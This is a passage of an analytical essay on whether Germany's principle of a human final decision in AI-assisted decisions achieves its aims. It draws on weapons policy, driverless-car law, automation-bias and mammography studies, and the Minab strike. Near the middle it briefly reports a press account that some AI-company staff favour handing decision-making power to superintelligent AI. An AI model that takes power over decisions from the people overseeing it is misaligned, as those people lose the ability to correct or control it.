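Germany also supports international efforts to outlaw lethal autonomous weapons, but the ministry's definition of them, agreed with the Foreign Office, is very narrow. It covers a weapon whose main purpose is to use lethal force solely against persons and which, without any human influence or control, perceives its surroundings, assesses them, decides, acts, evaluates the result and learns from it. A drone that hunts tanks on its own falls outside the definition because tanks are not persons. So does one that hunts soldiers but doesn't learn. Few, if any, weapons that an army would want to buy seem to meet every condition, so this commitment restricts Germany little.

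The distinction matters for the loitering munitions that the Bundeswehr is now acquiring from German makers such as Helsing and Stark. These drones circle over an area before diving onto a target. Helsing advertises that its HX-2 can find and engage targets without a data link, and that a human stays in or on the loop for critical decisions. Both claims can be true while the link works. If the enemy jams it, the drone either breaks off or continues with the launch as the last human decision. The ministry's criteria do not clearly rule out the second option if an officer has set the type of target, the area and the duration.

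This is defensible. Soldiers have fired homing missiles for decades without controlling the last seconds of flight, and if every shot needs a radio link, an enemy can stop an army from firing by jamming it. The ministry also expects opponents to give autonomous systems more and more authority. But a missile usually flies for seconds or minutes towards something its operator has chosen. A drone that searches a road for half an hour may find a vehicle that was not there at launch, and no one will have considered whether that vehicle is a legitimate target.

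The ministry is not fully consistent on responsibility. It requires documentation to clearly name a responsible "person or system component" for every decision, whereas the Study Commission's premise was that only a human can bear responsibility. The drafters may only have meant that engineers should be able to trace an error to its source, but the wording allows a decision to be attributed to a system component without naming any person.

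The framework guides the armed forces but gives no rights to anyone outside them. The AI Act does not provide such rights either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Germany is bound by an older law, the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires it to review the legality of every new weapon, with or without AI.

### Cars without a driver

The main counterexample is civilian, and the Bundestag adopted it openly. Since July 2021, the Road Traffic Act has allowed vehicles to drive in approved areas without a driver or anyone watching them continuously. The act replaces the driver with a "technical supervision" (*Technische Aufsicht*). Despite the name, this is a natural person, who can sit in a distant control room and does not steer.

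The vehicle normally makes all driving decisions, including when to brake. If it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, it has to stop in a safe condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. She may release the manoeuvre or leave the vehicle where it is, and she can deactivate the driving function at any time. A human therefore makes the final decision on crossing the line. But the legislators intended the vehicle to overrule the supervisor if she orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people. In that case, the act requires it to refuse and bring itself to a safe stop.

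Other safeguards replace the driver's decision. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must approve the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law must approve the area where it operates. Legislators also decided in advance that the system must give human life the highest priority and, if it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, may not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age. The vehicle's keeper is liable for damage regardless of fault, even though no human makes the final driving decision, and must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor.

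Legislators accepted this for driverless vehicles partly because they wanted German industry to lead and shuttles to serve places that buses do not reach. The more principled reason was safety. Human error contributes to most road accidents, and a government ethics commission had concluded in 2017 that automated driving is justifiable if it promises less harm than human drivers cause. A remote supervisor who had to approve each braking manoeuvre would make the vehicle more dangerous. Driving also differs from a benefits decision because nobody is owed reasons for it, and a pedestrian is unlikely to care whether a person considered her circumstances as long as the bus stops.

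This argument does not easily apply to the housing benefit office, where an official has time to read the file and the applicant may well want an explanation. It applies better to the drone without a data link, but the car's rules are meant to avoid killing anyone, and when a situation is unclear, the safe response for the car is to stop.

### Positions in the Bundestag

The parties have recently argued more about regulation in general than about who decides. On 10 June 2026, the Bundestag's digital committee recommended rejecting two opposition motions on AI. The Left's motion came closer to the principle. According to the *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the party considers AI in discretionary decisions highly problematic because it may be impossible to understand how a system reached its result. The Study Commission raised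 nearly the same objection in 2020. CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted against the Left's motion, and the Greens and the Left voted for it.

That vote is weak evidence of what the majority thinks about human decisions, because the motion also dealt with job losses, workplace surveillance and AI's electricity use. The CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD did not argue that machines should have the final say. The CDU/CSU thanked the government for its work on the EU's AI omnibus, which loosens the AI Act. The SPD argued that a government bill already met the motion's main aims and that developments in Brussels had made the motion outdated. The AfD objected that the motion would slow down competition, innovation and efficiency.

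The Greens' motion focused on supervision. The Bundestag's second *Beschlussempfehlung* (2026) of that day records that they wanted a well-staffed Federal Network Agency to enforce the AI Act and an end to AI-based biometric identification in public spaces. They also saw new risks from AI agents, but mainly for consumers, data protection and competition. The same three groups voted against the motion, and the Left abstained because it thought a newer Green proposal had made the motion unnecessary.

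In the debate, the Greens called for a compulsory register of where the state uses AI and for what purpose. Such a register could matter as much to people who receive official notices as a right to human review, because they have little reason to request a review if they do not know that AI was involved.

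## Whether a human final decision achieves its aims

Defenders of the human final decision argue that a person must decide because only people can be responsible, that a person catches the machine's errors, and that a person owes the citizen reasons and a hearing even if the machine is more accurate. *Better Together*, a 2025 article on the AI Act, similarly links human oversight to accountability, non-discrimination and empathy. One of these claims can fail while the others hold. For example, an official who never spots an error may still give an applicant a proper hearing.

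### Responsibility and control

The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023), the opinion that the Bundestag's president had requested in 2020, makes the argument from responsibility in most detail. Its central term is authorship (*Autorschaft*), the experience of being the originator of what one does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An action in the strict sense is purposive, intentional and controlled.
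2. Software has no intentions of its own, so it does not act, however much it changes the world.
3. Only someone who can act can bear moral responsibility. A machine that could do so would have to count as a person, which the council considers inappropriate for the foreseeable future.
4. Responsibility therefore stays with the people behind the system, in their different roles and sometimes as an institution.

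When Buyx, the council's chair, presented the opinion to journalists, her deputy, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, said that people can neither delegate their responsibility to machines nor share it with them (Buyx 2023, *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*).

Like the Study Commission's similar premise, this argument shows that somebody must answer for a notice, but not that a person must decide each case. Critics also object that a human signature can put the blame on the wrong person. If an official with ninety seconds per file signs a wrong refusal, the letter names her but not the people who chose the system and set her quota. The council's own definition supports this objection because it ties moral responsibility to the ability to influence events in an active, purposeful and controlled way, and an official who cannot check the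 result has very little of that ability. In 2022, the policy scholar Ben Green argued more broadly that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms give people a task they mostly cannot do, and so lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

Defenders can reply that the office should give the official real control, which would make it fair to hold her responsible. They can add that German civil servants are personally responsible for the legality of what they do and must raise doubts with their superiors. If a ministry programs an unlawful rule into a system, the system will apply it every time, whereas at least one of the officials otherwise applying it might object. This is an advantage of having people in the process, but it doesn't require a human decision in every case, because a few officials who regularly read a sample of notices could object just as well.

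### Do people catch the errors?

The Study Commission wanted research on whether officials contradict a machine's recommendation. Ruschemeier and Hondrich, in *Automation Bias in Public Administration* (2024), argue from psychological research that officials often will not. The law distinguishes human decisions from fully automated ones and relies on the human ones for fairness and quality, but in their view automation bias undermines that reliance. Ruschemeier (2023) writes that the risk grows where people routinely make many similar decisions, which is typical of a benefits office.

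Experience only partly protects people from being misled by AI. In Cologne in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were less accurate.

A larger experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found a more complicated problem than blind trust. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals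 earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

The researchers divided the professionals into three groups:

- 460 decided alone.
- 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

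Despite the warning, people followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair system did not, and those who used the generic one discriminated against women. But even when the system graded one applicant two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. The researchers therefore report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

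The stakes were small, since those in human resources earned about €6 on average. The generic system was also somewhat more accurate on the researchers' data, so following it was a mistake in terms of fairness but not necessarily profit. A real personnel manager has more information and more to lose. But the researchers later held interviews and workshops with 13 participants, and they report that participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. This gives little reason to expect much more resistance in a real company.

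Evidence from real decisions is more encouraging, though not quite for the reason defenders of the principle give. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed the screening of 461,818 women by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the study, called PRAIM, two radiologists read each mammogram, and for 260,739 women at least one of them used AI. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious images as "normal" in the worklist. If it rated an image highly suspicious, it showed an alert only after the radiologist had judged the image unsuspicious.

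After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They did not call back more women for further tests. The checking worked in both directions:

| | Software corrects radiologist | Radiologist corrects software |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Alert after the radiologist saw nothing suspicious | Radiologists doubted a "normal" tag |
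| Cases | 2,233 alerts shown, 1,077 accepted | 8,032 sent to a consensus conference |
| Women called back | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

Radiologists found 20 cancers in images the software had labelled normal, while the software caught about ten times as many that radiologists had missed. For each of those 20 cancers, radiologists also called back about 94 women who turned out not to have cancer. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the images labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and callbacks 15 percent lower. That is a strong argument for letting software settle the easy cases, although screening would then have missed the 20 cancers.

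PRAIM was not a randomised trial, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some preferred it for images already tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this. Several of them, including Bunk, worked for Vara, which makes the software. Part of the increase also came from very early tumours, some of which might never have become dangerous. The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and the researchers did not yet know how many of these rejections were right.

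### When review adds errors

Human review reduces the number of errors only if officials correct more than they introduce. Suppose a system prepares 10,000 housing benefit notices and gets 300 wrong. Officials review every notice and overrule the system in 100 cases, correcting 60 errors and introducing 40 new ones. The number of wrong notices falls from 300 to 280. At five minutes per notice, the review takes about 833 hours, which is roughly half a year's work for one official, or nearly 42 hours for each net error avoided.

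Review reduces the number of errors only if correct overrulings outnumber mistaken ones. An office can't tell whether this is the case just by counting how often its staff overrule the system. For example, 100 overrulings could consist of 40 correct ones and 60 mistaken ones, which would raise the number of errors from 300 to 320.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves. In the example, officials correct 20 percent of the wrong notices and wrongly change about 0.4 percent of the right ones. If a better system made only 100 errors in 10,000 notices and the officials performed as before, they would correct 20 notices and wrongly change about 41, so the review would raise the number of errors from 100 to 121. With fewer than about 202 errors in 10,000, applicants as a group would be better off without these officials' review.

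This calculation treats all errors as equal, but a family wrongly refused support may lose its flat, while a wrongful award costs the state some money. If officials mostly correct refusals and mostly make mistakes in the applicant's favour, the review could be worth having even when it adds errors overall. Officials might also learn to overrule the system less often as it improves. Still, the calculation shows that a rule that made sense for a weak system can do harm with a strong one, and the principle includes no test for when an office has reached that point.

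In some medical tasks, AI may be close to the point where people no longer need to decide every case. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in 2026, tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system detected 54.1 percent of the cancers, including those that appeared only in the following years, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader, and gave slightly more false alarms. When it replaced the second reader in a simulation, reading time fell by 32 percent and detection rose by 17.7 percent. However, when the team ran the system at 12 sites without letting it influence care, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that its thresholds needed adjusting. People still had to notice this, but they could do so without deciding every case.

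People in the AI industry also disagree about how far to hand decisions over to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, while Meta's AI chief and OpenAI's CEO spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026).

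### Reasons and a hearing

Comparing error rates doesn't settle whether a person owes the citizen reasons and a hearing. Even if a system decided housing benefit claims better than any official, an applicant might reasonably want a person to listen to her before the state decides her claim. At the Ethics Council's press conference, Judith Simon gave the example of software that predicts with 99 percent certainty that someone will commit a crime. She said nobody can know whether the person in front of them belongs to the remaining 1 percent.

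A human judge can't know that either, so the example alone does not favour people over machines. The supposed difference is that you can talk to a person and change her mind. The German Ethics Council makes this point about social services, where working out together what somebody needs can give that person a sense that they can achieve something. The Council argues that without this, even the effect of material help can quickly fade.

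But people may care more about the reasons for a decision than about whether a human made it. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people, selected to match the German population by age, gender and education, to rate the fairness of three official decisions on a seven-point scale. In one, a mother applies for a bilingual daycare place near her home and gets none. Some participants read a letter with a human signature, and others read one stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters also varied in the reasons they gave, from none to an explanation of her particular case, for example that the daycare centres she had named were full.

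Participants rated human decisions as fairer overall. The gap was more than 0.47 points when letters gave no individual reasons, but about 0.2 when they explained the particular case. The researchers estimated that an automated letter with such an explanation scored about 0.6 points higher than a human letter with no reasons. An office that wants people to feel fairly treated would therefore do better to improve its explanations than to have a person sign the decision. But participants rated imaginary cases, and someone who has actually lost a daycare place may judge fairness differently.

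Human review can also make a procedure look fairer than it is. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. When a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority, the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions disappeared overall, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberal participants, the gap only narrowed. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight legitimises a flawed process. Public approval is therefore poor evidence that the people affected have had a hearing.

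Germany's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a hearing before an authority interferes with someone's rights, but the authority may skip it when issuing notices by automatic means. It may also omit the reasons for such notices if the individual case doesn't call for them. A citizen may therefore get no hearing even when no official is reading her file.

The argument is strongest when the decision-maker can still be persuaded, as in a discretionary decision about rent arrears. When the law fixes the amount, a hearing mostly serves to collect facts, which a good form or even a chatbot could do. A defender could reply that a machine can't truly hear people because it doesn't understand what they tell it. Experiments can't refute that claim, but it is harder to defend for a €12 correction than for a decision to take a child into care.

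### Speed, volume and the Minab strike

A human check is only useful if the person has time for it. In the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines data from satellites, drones and other sources to identify possible targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That averages about one every 86 seconds, although several teams presumably worked at once. Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. Analysts cited by NDTV warn that such tools leave very little time to verify their output.

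On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), while other counts are somewhat higher. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible.

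Press accounts disagree about AI's part in the school strike. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) summarises the *Times* account, in which old intelligence still listed the school as part of the neighbouring military base, although a fence had gone up between them at some point from 2013 to 2016. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were at fault. In September, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who also blamed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated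 Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, the strike had the human decision that German weapons policy also values, but that decision did not save the school, probably because the person and the system relied on the same outdated information. Someone who can refuse a system's recommendation but has only the system's information will usually agree with it. A recent satellite image might have helped more than another person's approval.

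Defenders of the principle can instead argue that the military had too little human judgement if staffing cuts removed people who would have checked the target. Both readings fit what is public so far, and both suggest that final authority achieves little when the person who holds it lacks time and independent information.

### Proposed repairs

Most proposed remedies try to make it possible for people to disagree with the system, first by giving them time and training. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues studied asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A poster from Ruschemeier and Hondrich's research project, the University of Hagen's *Verifizierbarkeit als minimale Anforderung für Human Oversight*, names three factors in human oversight: how hard the system's output is to verify, whether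 the user is able to verify it, and the working conditions. Strength in one doesn't compensate for weakness in another, so time and training don't help if nobody can verify the output.

The German Ethics Council suggests examining whether officials should have to justify following a recommendation instead of departing from it. This would reverse the usual incentive, since agreeing is normally easier. It could also lead officials to overrule correct recommendations more often, or to paste the same justification into every file, which a chatbot could write for them.

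People could instead record their own judgement before they see the machine's. PRAIM did this for suspicious images, and Eisemann and colleagues say that it limits automation bias. But radiologists could see the "normal" tag in advance. They spent a median of 16 seconds on images with that tag, compared with 30 seconds on images without a tag or alert, and the researchers concede that the tag may exploit automation bias. In a benefits office, an independent judgement means working out the claim twice, which uses up most of the time the system was supposed to save. Requiring an independent judgement would make more sense for a random sample, or for decisions with severe consequences.

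Auditors could find out whether the officials' overrulings do any good, but they would have to re-examine both the overruled notices and a sample of the accepted ones. In the invented example, 240 of the 9,900 accepted notices are still wrong, so a random sample of 500 should contain about 12 of them. The office could manage this amount of work and would learn far more from it than from the overruling rate alone. For military systems, Hudson's commentary calls for a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

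The most radical remedy is to give up the human final decision in routine cases and keep it for contested or discretionary ones. Schleswig-Holstein's AI objection already works roughly like this. HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, found in a case study on lending that human judgement matters particularly in ambiguous cases. If 500 of the 10,000 applicants contested their notices, officials could use the 833 hours to spend 100 minutes on each of them instead of five.

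However, wronged applicants who never object would not get their 100 minutes. An office that adopts this fix therefore also needs to audit uncontested notices and correct the errors it finds without waiting for an objection.
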